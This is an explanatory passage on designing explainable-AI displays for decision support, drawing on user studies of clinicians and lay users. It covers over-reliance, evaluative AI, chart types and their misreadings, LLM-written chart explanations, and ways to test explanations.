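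Wang and colleagues recommend showing the base rate to counter availability bias, because the doctor's mistake is about how common the disease is. Many designers instead show how certain the system is of its prediction. Wang and colleagues suggest taking the base rate from the training data or from the starting value to which SHAP adds its attributions. Either source can give the wrong rate. Developers sometimes balance their training data so that every outcome is equally common, which removes the real base rate. In the diabetes tool, SHAP starts from the average score, which converts to a risk of 18%. The average risk is 20%, and the two differ because averaging scores is different from averaging probabilities.

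To counter anchoring, the display has to make the doctor consider other answers. Attributions for several outcomes might show her that a fast heart rate, which she took as a sign of a heart attack, also counts towards an infection. This doesn't help with the diabetes tool, because its attributions for "no flag" are the bars for "flag" with the signs reversed.

Counterfactuals are more useful there. Wang and colleagues link them to the psychologist Gary Klein's "premortem", in which a person supposes that her decision was wrong and works out why. For example, if a patient's flag would disappear with a glucose level just 0.1 lower, the doctor may want to repeat the blood test.

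Wang and colleagues also suggest letting doctors test a diagnosis by changing the inputs. Some evidence suggests this may not help much. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) found that participants agreed with wrong predictions about as often with interactive explanations as with static ones. But in two of its three tasks, they were more likely to find the AI's help useful when the explanations were interactive.

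To counter confirmation bias, an interface can reverse the usual order of showing the result first and the details on request. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which expert doctors tended to reason from the findings to a diagnosis, while novices started with a diagnosis and looked for findings to match it. They therefore recommend showing the findings and their attributions first. But an attribution is always for a particular outcome, so a chart of what counts towards a heart attack reveals the diagnosis too early. Showing only the patient's values at first avoids this.

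### Fourteen clinicians in intensive care

Wang and colleagues tried these remedies in their diagnostic aid for intensive care. They trained its model on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, using XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The inputs were 17 of a patient's vital signs from the first 24 hours, each summarised by 7 statistics over 7 time windows, giving 833 features. The model estimated the patient's risk of each of several conditions, such as shock and heart attack.

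The screen showed the vital signs over time, the risk of each condition, SHAP attributions and counterfactual rules. Most explanations combined the 833 features into the 17 vital signs they came from, because a chart with 833 bars would be too hard to read.

The 14 clinicians worked in internal medicine at one hospital. They were 24 to 29 years old and had on average 2.9 years of work experience, but only about two months in intensive care. Each session lasted about 30 minutes and covered one or two real cases, and participants could use as much of the screen as they liked.

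Some of the remedies worked as planned. Most participants wanted to form their own view before seeing the AI's diagnosis, and one checked the vital signs first "instead of being influenced by system prediction". Some assumed that their own diagnosis was wrong and looked for another, as in a premortem. One of them found the counterfactuals useful for ranking possible diagnoses, although nobody can change a patient's history.

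Only one participant started with the AI's predictions. He did so on his second case, after seeing that the system had been accurate on the first, and got it wrong. This illustrates misplaced trust, but it is a single case.

Participants used other parts of the screen differently from what the researchers had expected:

- They did not trust a single similarity score for ranking past patients. They wanted to see patients with similar complaints and vital signs, whatever the diagnosis, and compare the values themselves.
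- They wanted base rates for patients like theirs, not for everyone.
- When a predicted risk surprised them, they often skipped the attributions and went straight to the vital signs.
- Some found the long counterfactual rules tedious, though one skimmed them quickly for anything unexpected.
- One thought the attributions contradicted each other, because the two blood pressure readings pointed in opposite directions for a heart attack.

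Above all, the clinicians returned to raw data. They asked for examination notes and heart tracings that the model had never used, and one said that she could not diagnose anyone from vital signs alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that a system should give access to this data even if the model does not use it for its prediction. They also recommend grouping related features, which would have helped with the blood pressure readings.

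The study had no control group and did not measure accuracy, so it can't show that any remedy reduced a bias. The researchers sometimes prompted participants to consider a particular explanation, and they left the effect of wrong predictions and explanations for later work.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A doctor who overestimates her tool's accuracy can make poor decisions even if she reasons carefully. Researchers usually judge whether trust is well placed by counting how often people follow the system's advice when it is wrong (over-reliance) and reject it when it is right (under-reliance).

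Suppose an AI chooses between two options and is right in 80 of 100 cases. With only two options, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. The table shows what might happen if the designers add a persuasive explanation.

| | Advice only | Advice with a persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed when right (80 cases) | 76 | 79 |
| Followed when wrong (20 cases) | 12 | 17 |
| Under-reliance | 4 of 80 (5%) | 1 of 80 (about 1%) |
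| Over-reliance | 12 of 20 (60%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Correct decisions | 76 + 8 = 84 | 79 + 3 = 82 |

With the explanation, users follow the advice in 96 cases instead of 88, but they make two fewer correct decisions overall, gaining three and losing five. A company that measured only acceptance would wrongly count the explanation as a success.

The same explanation could improve decisions if the AI were more accurate. If the AI were right in 95 of 100 cases and users followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, the explanation would raise the number of correct decisions from about 92 to about 95. It helps only when the AI's accuracy is above about 87%. To tell whether an explanation helps, a designer therefore needs to know how often the system is wrong as well as the two reliance rates. She may also have to weigh the errors, since a missed cancer is usually worse than an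 unnecessary scan.

### Four explanation types compared

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) tested whether common explanations help people understand a model, recognise when it is uncertain, and trust it appropriately. They compared feature importance, feature contributions (attributions), similar cases and counterfactuals against a control with no explanation.

In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants had reported knowing more about the first subject. Each person worked through 32 cases, and the model was confident about only some of them. For each case, they made a prediction, saw the model's prediction with or without an explanation, and then made a final prediction.

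In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, people's knowledge of the subject made a large difference to how well the explanations worked. Many of the explanations achieved none of the three aims on the forest task. On the reoffending task, attributions achieved more of the aims than the other types, and counterfactuals did not seem to improve trust calibration. The extended version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, added a third experiment and found that attributions kept their advantage when the model was complex.

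A likely reason is that people can compare attributions with what they already believe. Someone who sees that a model treated a long criminal record as evidence against reoffending will suspect a mistake, but few people know whether a given slope or soil should count towards a prediction of spruce. If so, a doctor could benefit more from the diabetes tool's bars than her patient would. However, the evidence comes from only two tasks, which differ in more than familiarity, and participants reported their own knowledge, which may not match what they actually knew.

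The result for counterfactuals counts against recommending them just because people prefer contrastive explanations. Knowing what would change a prediction may do little to help people judge whether it is right.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Wang and Yin's participants always made their own prediction first. This is one of several cognitive forcing designs, which make people think before they can accept advice. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, list three others: showing the advice only on request, making people wait 30 seconds for it, and showing an explanation without the advice.

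These designs have had modest results. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) summarises experiments by Buçinca and others in which cognitive forcing slightly reduced over-reliance, mainly because participants rejected more of the wrong advice. Their overall performance did not change significantly, and they liked these designs least. According to Miller, the experimenters attributed this to people's reluctance to spend mental effort.

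Whether people see the AI's answer before or after making their own decision also involves a trade-off. In the studies that Le and colleagues review, people who saw the AI's answer first were faster and more confident, but more likely to anchor on it. Making people decide first reduced over-reliance on wrong advice. But doctors can also anchor on their own early diagnosis. Radiologists made less use of the AI's advice after committing to a view, even though the AI was more accurate.

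People who commit to a judgement before seeing an AI's don't always stick to it. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study for a working group of the British medicines regulator. Eight clinicians judged whether ten synthetic patients were at high risk of a heart attack and named the features that most influenced their judgement. They then saw a neural network's diagnosis, its confidence and explanations that included LIME attributions.

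At first, the majority of the clinicians were right about six patients and the network about eight. They disagreed about six patients, and in five of these cases the clinicians switched to the network's answer. Accuracy improved, but in one of the five cases the clinicians gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. These counts imply that the majority ended up right about nine patients, one more than the network alone.

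The regulators on the panel saw the wrong switch as a sign of automation bias. The network's confidence would not have been a reliable warning. In two other examples that Alattal and colleagues showed the panel, the network was 97% confident in both diagnoses, and one was wrong. Ten patients are too few to estimate how often such errors happen. The study also can't show what the explanations contributed, because no group saw the advice without them.

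Deciding first gives a doctor something to compare with the advice. It doesn't help her work out who is right when the two differ.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller argues that these designs still make the basic mistake of building the system around the machine's answer. He asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgment, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always says which decision is right and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. Most decision-support systems behave like Bluster, and cognitive forcing only delays their recommendations.

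Miller's alternative is evaluative AI, which others call hypothesis-driven support. The system may rule out unlikely options, but it need not make a recommendation. The user chooses which options to examine, and the system shows evidence for and against each.

His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, which can fall into seven categories. The tool highlights the three most plausible without ranking them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool shows her that the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then look at melanoma in the same way.

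The diabetes tool gives the 58-year-old woman from the records a predicted risk of 42% and doesn't flag her. An ordinary explanation would defend this result by mentioning her exercise, which lowers her score by 0.3 points. Her other three features raise it compared with the average person: glucose by 0.72 points, BMI by 0.5 and age by 0.24. A doctor who saw both sides might order a test she would otherwise have skipped because the tool didn't flag the patient.

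Miller's argument rests on research showing that experts tend to think of a few likely options by intuition and then test them. In Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Those who did best quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it.

This seems to conflict with the advice of Wang and colleagues, who discourage doctors from starting with a hypothesis. Both can be right if the harm comes from looking only for supporting evidence. A display that always includes the contrary evidence would then help even a doctor who starts with a hypothesis. Miller also warns against treating intuition as an error to suppress, because it contains much of an expert's knowledge.

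He admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort than accepting one. He recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the user has time and is accountable for the result. When he asked more than 100 people at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. This is weak evidence, because participants in the cognitive forcing experiments disliked the designs that made them think.

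Doctors may have another reason to prefer evidence. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites a study in which some intensive-care and emergency doctors wanted help forming and testing hypotheses rather than risk scores that could challenge their authority. That study did not measure how either kind of help affected their decisions.

### Calculating the evidence

Le and colleagues turned Miller's proposal into a working method using the weight of evidence, a measure of how far a finding supports a hypothesis. For a hypothesis h and a finding x, it is

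weight of evidence = ln [ P(x given h) / P(x given not h) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose 50% of people with diabetes have a BMI above 30, compared with 25% of people without it. The weight of a BMI above 30 is then ln 2, or about +0.69, which doubles the odds of diabetes. If the base rate is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the odds become 1 to 2 and the probability rises to 33%. If regular exercise is half as common among people with diabetes as among people without it, its weight is −0.69, and the probability for a patient with both features returns to 20%.

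Adding weights like this assumes that the findings are independent among people with the disease and among people without it. Exercise and BMI are related, so the sum would be only approximate. Le and colleagues also suggest letting users decide how much weight each finding gets. A skin doctor could set the weight of dense hair in a photograph to zero, because the hair is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

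*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the same measure to images. Its demonstration uses visual concepts, rather than individual pixels, as evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

### Does removing the recommendation help?

Le and colleagues tested their method on 302 members of the public, who judged whether house prices were low, medium or high. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the AI's answer and the evidence behind it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the answer, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices. Participants did not know that the AI was wrong about 6 of the 12 houses.

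| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence for the hidden answer | Evidence for all three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The last two groups saw no recommendation, so for them "reliance" means agreement with the AI's hidden answer. Their over-reliance hardly differs, so hiding the answer seems to account for the whole drop in over-reliance. Showing evidence for every option mainly reduced under-reliance, without taking people noticeably longer.

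The Brier score measures whether people are confident when they are right and doubtful when they are wrong. It is the average squared difference between their stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. The third group scored significantly better than the other two, but every group's average was worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always claiming 50% confidence.

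The results also depend on how often the AI is wrong. In the experiment, participants agreed with the AI when it was right, or disagreed when it was wrong, in about 54% of responses when they saw its recommendation and 61% when they saw evidence for all three answers. If the AI had been right in 80% of cases and people had behaved the same way, the figures would have been 71% and 70%. The recommendation would give the higher figure once the AI's accuracy exceeded about 76%. People might behave differently with a more accurate AI, but the experiment doesn't show that removing its recommendations would help them.

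In a second experiment, 95 other people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence for all three prices referred to it more often than the other groups, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. Those who saw evidence for a hidden answer often ignored it because they couldn't tell which price it supported. Gajos and Mamykina's food experiments, in which people learned most from an explanation without a recommendation, avoided this problem because a fact about avocados makes clear which meal it supports.

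Evidence can mislead people as effectively as a recommendation. For one house, all the evidence for a "medium" price was positive and there was strong evidence against "high". Everyone who saw this display chose "medium", but the price was high. Anyone can add up the evidence and work out what the AI would have recommended, so the AI still influences people when the display hides its recommendation.

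*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the evidence easier to challenge by representing it with computational argumentation. These methods treat claims as arguments that can support or attack each other. Several models with different sources could then supply arguments for and against a hypothesis, and a user could contest a particular step in the reasoning. The proposal is a research agenda and has not yet been tested with users.

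Measuring only accuracy can also miss an effect of removing the recommendation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) had 290 people in Britain judge whether a theme was present in a text. Some had no AI, some saw a recommendation (alone, with an explanation, or with a way to explore alternatives), and some explored the evidence without a recommendation. The study separately measured how well people distinguished texts with the theme from those without it and how inclined they were to say the theme was present.

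Two doctors can be equally accurate but differ in how readily they diagnose a disease. Suppose each examines 50 patients with the disease and 50 without it. The first finds 45 of the cases but wrongly diagnoses 15 healthy people, while the second finds 35 and wrongly diagnoses 5. Both are right about 80 of the 100 patients, but the first misses 5 people who need treatment and the second misses 15. A hospital that compared only accuracy would not notice if a new display shifted a doctor from the first pattern to the second.

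## Choosing charts, text or dialogue

A designer who knows what information users need still has to decide how to show it. The same attributions can appear as bars, steps, a sentence or a chatbot's reply, and people may understand them in one form but misread them in another.

### Common displays for each element

The table combines two lists of the displays that XAI developers usually choose, one from Wang et al. and one from Jin et al. Most of the goals come from the reasons EUCA's participants gave in interviews for picking a card, so they reflect preferences rather than measured performance. Some of the misreadings come from the same interviews, and others follow from how the displays work.

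| Information | Display | Goal it suits | What it leaves out | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions of a few features | Bar or tornado chart | Checking a prediction | Where the score started and ended | The longest bar is the best thing to change |
| The same attributions, added up | Waterfall chart | Following how the score was reached | Other orders of the steps | One step tipped the result |
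| Attributions of pixels or words | Heatmap over the image or text | Finding where to look | Why the area matters | A bright area must contain a fault |
| Effect of one feature | Line plot | Changing an outcome; detecting bias | The other features | The line applies to everyone |
| Joint effect of two features | Coloured grid | Weighing two changes against each other | All other features | Dark cells are common cases, not high risks |
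| Clauses | Written rule | Communicating; writing a report | How close a value is to the threshold | People wrote the rule for the AI to follow |
| Clauses | Tree diagram | Telling similar cases apart | How close a value is to the threshold | The tree is the whole model, not a simplified copy |
| A few instances | Side-by-side table | Comparing a prediction with known cases | Which differences mattered | Every difference affected the prediction |
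| Many instances | Scatterplot | Seeing which cases are alike | What the axes stand for | Nearby points are alike in every way |

### Three charts of one prediction

A bar chart for the patient with the 69% risk has four horizontal bars that extend to the right from the same vertical line: glucose (0.8), BMI (0.6), exercise (0.6) and age (0.3). The chart shows what counted most, and the shared starting line makes the lengths easy to compare. It doesn't show how high her risk is. A tool that started the average person at −4 instead of −1.5 could give her the same four bars but a risk of 15%.

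A tornado chart is a bar chart with bars on both sides of the line, sorted from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom. It suits the unflagged 58-year-old woman better because the bar for her exercise (−0.3) points left while the bars for her other three features point right, so she can see what counted for and against a flag.

A waterfall chart shows how the tool got from the average person's result to the patient's. Each bar begins where the previous one ended. The patient's chart starts at −1.5, which the designer can label 18%. Glucose raises the score to −0.7, BMI to −0.1, exercise to 0.5 and age to 0.8, or 69%. Unlike the bar chart, it shows the starting and final scores, but the bars are harder to compare because they start at different points.

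The order of the steps can mislead her. If the chart marks the threshold at 0, the exercise bar crosses it, so she may conclude that her lack of exercise caused the flag. But no single feature decided the result, because she would still be flagged if any one of the four were moved to the average. Which bar crosses the threshold depends on the order the designer chose. If age had been third, the age bar would have crossed it, and if the order had been exercise, BMI and then glucose, the glucose bar would have.

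Neither chart shows what would happen if she exercised more. For that she needs a line plot, with weekly hours of exercise along the bottom and predicted risk up the side. With her other three features held fixed, the line falls from 75% with no exercise to 55% at 3 hours and 27% at 7. It crosses the 50% threshold at about 3 hours 40 minutes. A dot at 1 hour marks how much she exercises now.

EUCA's participants used such plots to decide whether a change was worth the effort. One said that a small increase in exercise made a big difference to the risk, but that it would be less helpful to someone on the flat part of the curve. Another wanted plots for gender, age and ethnicity to check the diabetes tool for bias. (For a feature with separate categories, such as gender, a bar chart replaces the line.)

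The designer also has to decide whether the line should show an average or one person. In *Explanation User Interfaces*, Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) describe both versions. A partial dependence plot averages the predictions over many people, while an individual conditional expectation plot has a separate line for each person. These lines can differ greatly. For someone with average glucose, BMI and age, the line starts at 35% with no exercise and never reaches the threshold. The patient's own prediction of 69% would lie far above that line, and she could not use it to find out how to lose her flag.

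Many EUCA participants looked for their own position on the plot, and the researchers added a marker for it after the first five interviews. One participant asked for a curve based on features similar to his own, which is close to what an individual line provides.

### Grids, rules, cases and heatmaps

Unlike a line plot, a grid can show that two smaller changes might be enough together. The grid below gives the patient's predicted risk for several combinations of BMI and exercise, with her glucose level and age fixed.

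| BMI | 1 hour a week | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 69% | 62% | 55% | 48% |
| 30 | 62% | 55% | 48% | 40% |
| 27 | 55% | 48% | 40% | 33% |

She can see that she would no longer be flagged with a BMI of 30 and 3 hours of exercise. Developers usually show such a grid as a heatmap, with a colour in each cell instead of a number. Only a few of EUCA's participants could read the heatmap card correctly. Printing the percentages, as here, would spare readers from matching colours to a key, but the study did not test that version.

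The number of possible grids also grows quickly, from 6 pairs with four features to 190 with twenty. One participant wanted to click on any two features to see their relationship, but also wanted the system to point out the pairs that mattered and leave out the rest.

Designers of written rules have to balance length against precision. Several participants liked that the rules resembled human explanations, but one complained that a short rule for recognising a bird "could apply to so many other birds". Jin and colleagues cite an experiment by Narayanan and others in which 600 online workers interpreted sets of rules. Almost every kind of added complexity slowed the workers down, but extra rules and new features slowed them much more than repeated features did. A designer who needs a longer explanation should therefore reuse features the reader has already seen.

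Unlike written rules, a tree diagram shows the alternative to each step on the neighbouring branch, so a user can see what would have led to a different result. Its main drawback is its size. Jin and colleagues suggest trimming trees and rules, and highlighting the branch or clauses that apply to the user's case.

For individual cases, participants wanted tables. One didn't want to read other patients' records as text and asked for the features side by side, with the important ones highlighted. Another wanted a layout like a product comparison, with his own house at the top and similar houses below.

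A scatterplot can show hundreds of cases at once. Wang and colleagues describe plots that compress many features into two dimensions, so that similar cases appear close together. A doctor could quickly see whether her patient is surrounded by flagged patients, but the axes no longer represent familiar measures such as glucose or age. The intensive care clinicians who distrusted a single similarity score would probably distrust these distances for the same reason.

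Heatmaps over images show users where to look. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, use one that colours the part of a circuit board where a model detected an anomaly. It doesn't show what is wrong, but an inspector can examine the part herself. In the factory study that supplied the image, heatmaps raised inspectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and faultless boards) from 88.6% to 96.3%.

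Cálem, Moreira and Jorge (2024), in *Intelligent systems in healthcare*, reviewed 42 interfaces suitable for medical diagnosis and report that experts found heatmaps uninformative, although heatmaps showed more promise with novices and junior staff. One possible reason is that experienced radiologists already know where to look and need to know what the abnormality means.

### Matching the display to the task

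Cognitive fit theory can guide the choice between displays of the same information. The information-systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed it in 1991 to explain why experiments comparing graphs with tables had produced conflicting results. She argued that people perform better when the presentation matches the task. Graphs suit spatial tasks, such as comparing amounts or seeing a trend, while tables suit symbolic tasks, such as reading off an exact value. When the presentation doesn't match the task, people have to convert the information in their heads, which takes time and can introduce errors.

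The diabetes tool has tasks of both kinds. Finding the feature that counted most means comparing sizes, so bars work well. Checking the glucose level against a laboratory report requires the number 6.5. A doctor who had only the glucose bar would have to divide 0.8 by the weight and add the average to recover that number. A sentence such as "more than 3 hours 40 minutes a week" works best for a patient who wants an exercise target, but the line plot is better if she wants to know whether a fifth hour would still make a difference.

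Real decisions often combine several such tasks, which is another reason to print each value beside its bar.

The theory assumes that the display contains the right information for the task. The house seller could not learn what to renovate from a chart of feature contributions, however clear it was. The theory also covers graphs and tables in general. It is reasonable to apply it to XAI displays, but that is not evidence that people perform better with the recommended chart.

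### How people misread charts

Technical training does not prevent people from misreading explanation plots. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two common explanation tools, SHAP and one that fits a model people can read as a set of line plots, and surveyed 197 others. Few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed, and many trusted the tools too much or misused them. If people who build models misread such plots, designers can't expect a doctor to understand them after a short briefing.

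The clinicians in the intensive-care study thought the separate bars of a tornado chart meant that each vital sign acted independently, so the opposing blood pressure bars seemed contradictory.

Wang and colleagues advise grouping the two readings, which removes the apparent contradiction but can make blood pressure look less important than either reading was to the model. If the attributions were +0.5 and −0.3, for example, a single bar labelled "blood pressure" would show +0.2. A doctor should therefore be able to open the bar to see the separate values.

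Two displays can also look alike and mean different things. Some of EUCA's participants confused the attribution card with the counterfactual card because both highlighted features. A highlight on the attribution card marked a feature that was important to the prediction, while one on the counterfactual card marked a feature that would have to change to produce another prediction. A designer who uses both cards could reserve colour for importance and write changes out, as in "1 hour → 4 hours".

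Cálem and colleagues found that feature contributions were the most common type of explanation in medical interfaces, usually shown as bar charts. In several of the user studies they reviewed, people unfamiliar with machine learning misunderstood these explanations or preferred another type. These results don't show whether the problem was the bar charts or the feature contributions themselves. Someone who mistakes a large contribution for a cause would probably make the same mistake if it were described in a sentence.

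### The same information in different displays

To isolate the effect of the display, an experiment has to keep the information constant and change only its form. *Visual, Textual or Hybrid* (2021), by Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, comes close. Experts and lay users worked with charts and with written explanations of a model's predictions. The lay users preferred the charts but performed significantly worse with them, so a designer who had asked only for preferences would have chosen the worse display for them. In a second round, explanations that combined charts and text led to better understanding than charts alone, especially among lay users.

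In other comparisons, the information differs as well as the form. Truss and colleagues asked 128 people to rate their understanding of seven AI models, each with its own type of chart. The ratings were lowest for a SHAP beeswarm plot, which has a row for each feature and, in each row, a dot for each case. A dot's position shows the feature's attribution in that case, its colour shows whether the feature's value was high or low, and thick clusters show where many cases lie. Without accompanying text, this plot averaged 3.11 on a five-point scale.

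The ratings can't be used to rank the charts, because participants may also have been responding to the subjects and labels. The chart with the highest rating highlighted words in a biography to predict a person's job, while the beeswarm plot, which got a low rating, was about quality in manufacturing. Participants may have found jobs easier to understand. Some feature labels may also have been obscure, since they came unchanged from the original studies. The beeswarm plot's low rating is still unsurprising, because readers have to combine a lot of signals in it.

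How often developers use a chart is also a poor guide to which one to choose. Cappuccio and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on explanation interfaces and found that heatmaps, bar charts and trend lines were the most common visual displays. They counted 76 uses of visual explanations, 50 of text and only 6 of natural language. Heatmaps are probably ahead partly because many systems work with images.

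The review also shows why there is so little evidence for choosing one format over another. Researchers measured trust in 33 cases and understandability in 30, but task performance in only 14, so most of these interfaces have no evidence of how well people worked with their charts. A study that tests only one display also can't show whether another would have been better.

### How much to show at once

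A screen with every chart in the table would overwhelm most people. The usual remedy, called details on demand, is to show a short explanation first and let users open the rest if they want it. One of EUCA's participants suggested clicking on a bar to see the line plot for that feature. He expected only people who wanted more information to click. Anything all users need to see, such as a missing blood test, should therefore be on the first screen.

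A few participants suggested hiding features whose attributions fall below a cut-off. This makes a chart easier to read but could hide an error. For the patient whose glucose level was entered as 5.0 instead of 9.5, a cut-off of 0.5 would remove the wrong value from the chart, because its attribution is only −0.4. Hiding small bars is safer if the full list of inputs stays visible elsewhere.

Details on demand limits how much information is shown at once, so it is compatible with Wang and colleagues' advice about order, which is to show the findings before the prediction. A screen could first show the patient's few most relevant values, then the prediction, and keep the remaining charts behind a button.

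*An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, 2026) describes a two-level display for a system that recommends ventilator settings in intensive care. The first level, beside the recommendation, warns of unusual input values and shows the system's certainty as a traffic light, a percentage and a label. The second level has tabs for the inputs, the importance of each feature and a rule that approximates the recommendation.

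Four physicians and four nurses from a German university hospital discussed mock-ups of the display in separate groups. Both groups liked the first level, but they wanted different things from the second.

| Part of the display | Physicians | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| List of inputs | Most detailed version, with values and times | Shortest version, showing only what was available or missing |
| Feature importance | Bar chart of the top seven | Bar chart of the top seven, though they doubted they would use it |
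| Value that triggered a warning | Not important on the first screen | Important on the first screen |
| No unusual values | Show a message that there is no warning | Leave the space empty |
| Rule | Remove it | Not shown to them |

The nurses asked for the exact value behind a warning and a way to correct it, so a shortened version of the physicians' screen might leave out the number they most wanted.

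Both groups rejected a version of the importance chart that also showed earlier recommendations as a coloured table. The physicians thought it useful for research but not for daily work. They objected more strongly to the rule, which was shown as text and as a tree, because they feared it would oversimplify the model and mislead non-experts. This objection was about the content, so changing the format would not have resolved it.

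People can also understand a display and still have no use for it. Both groups correctly identified the feature with an importance of 80% in the importance chart, but one physician asked what consequences to draw from it. The physicians suggested removing the numbers from the axis because only the relative lengths mattered to them.

The study had only eight participants, too few to establish what physicians and nurses in general want. The physicians had also helped develop the system, while the nurses were new to it, which may explain part of the difference. Jung collected preferences and simple reading checks, but didn't test whether either group would choose better ventilator settings with the display.

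### Letting a language model explain the chart

If people struggle with a chart, a designer can put a written explanation beside it. Language models make this easy. Truss and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol images of their seven charts, along with facts about each prediction model and its task. They told it to state what the AI does, name the chart type, explain how to read the chart and what it shows in this case, and give an analogy and a practical implication. The 128 participants, recruited online, rated all seven charts both with and without the text.

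| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Chart only | Chart and text |
|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model works" | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Trust in the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Adding text raised perceived understanding for every chart, most of all for the circuit-board heatmap (by 0.53 points) and the beeswarm plot (by 0.41), which had the lowest ratings without text. People who rarely used XAI tools gained more than those who used them often. An earlier experiment with 63 other participants and an older model, GPT-4o, gave similar results. Only 75 of the 128 participants in the main experiment passed all the attention and honesty checks, but the gains were about the same among them.

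Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have helped people understand the charts, or that logical-sounding explanations may have given them an illusion of understanding. They can't tell which, because the experiment did not test whether anyone understood the charts better.

Fluent text could raise the ratings without improving comprehension in several ways. Following an explanation is easier than producing one, so a reader who agrees with each sentence may assume that she could have worked out the explanation from the chart. Text also relieves the discomfort of not knowing what to make of a chart, whether or not the interpretation is correct. A reader may also mistake familiarity with the subject for knowledge of the model. For example, after being told that an AI inspects circuit boards, she knows more about its purpose but not about how it will judge the next board.

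The text also contained information that was not in the charts. The prompt included an instruction to mention improvements in accuracy where available, and the explanation of the heatmap ended with the inspectors' better results. A reader could reasonably trust the system more after learning this, even if she still couldn't read the heatmap. The trust ratings therefore can't be attributed solely to a better explanation of the chart.

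Nearly all of the rise in trust was statistically associated with the rise in perceived understanding. This fits the idea that people trust a model more once they understand it, but it fits equally well with the idea that a pleasant text makes people answer both questions more favourably. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, a difference that could be due to chance. Either the text saved them time with the charts or many of them skimmed it.

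In the diabetes tool, a comforting explanation could mislead the patient. Suppose a language model writes this beside her bar chart: "Your glucose level influenced the result most, followed by your weight and low level of exercise. Bringing your weight closer to average would help protect you." The patient might rate her understanding 5 out of 5. If asked whether an average BMI would remove the flag, she would probably say yes, but her risk would still be 55%. The explanation's second sentence also turns a comparison with the average person into medical advice, which the chart does not support.

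When a language model describes a chart, it may misdescribe it, and the chart itself may misrepresent the prediction model. A developer can reduce the risk of misdescription by generating the text from the numbers behind the chart instead of an image of it. Truss and colleagues mention a system called XAIstories, which writes narratives from SHAP values and counterfactuals, although its evaluation covered matters such as how convincing the narratives were. For a tool with four features, a template with blanks for the values would be enough, and its text would never contain invented reasons.

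Many of EUCA's participants found text alone insufficient for recognising a bird and said they would ideally have words and pictures together. Szymanski and colleagues measured better understanding with combined explanations, which is stronger evidence for using both forms than the participants' preference.

### Asking instead of reading

Dialogue lets users ask questions that the writer of an explanation did not expect. Truss and colleagues describe TalkToModel, a system that lets people question a machine-learning model in ordinary language, and report that such conversational systems have improved measured task performance. Measured performance is better evidence than users' ratings of their own understanding, but it does not isolate the effect of conversation, because people who can ask questions also receive different information.

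Truss and colleagues point out that dialogue only works if people know what to ask. A patient who believes the factor with the longest bar is the best one to change has no reason to ask whether it is. A designer could put a few suggested questions beside the chart, such as "What would remove the flag?", much as Laksa offered its users a menu.

The source of the reply matters more than its wording. Suppose the patient asks whether three hours of exercise would be enough to remove the flag. Because three hours is the average, a language model given only her bar chart may wrongly answer that it would. If the model instead runs the diabetes tool with the new value, the tool returns 55%, and the model can answer that the flag would stay.

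## Testing whether an explanation meets its goal

To test whether an explanation meets its goal, a designer has to give users a task with right and wrong answers, and each goal needs a different task.

### A task for each goal

| Goal | What the participant does | Score | How to do well without the explanation's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find causes and faults | Looks for errors that researchers planted in some records | Errors found, and correct records wrongly reported | Report every record as faulty |
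| Learn the task | Judges new cases after the AI and its explanations are gone | Improvement on her accuracy at the start | Remember the practice cases |
| Predict the system | Says what the model will output for new cases | Outputs correctly predicted | Give the true answer, if the model is nearly always right |
| Control the outcome | Changes a case so that the output changes | Changes that work when researchers run them through the model | Make an enormous change |
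| Decide well | Makes decisions with advice that is sometimes wrong | Accuracy, with over-reliance and under-reliance counted separately | Accept everything from an accurate AI |

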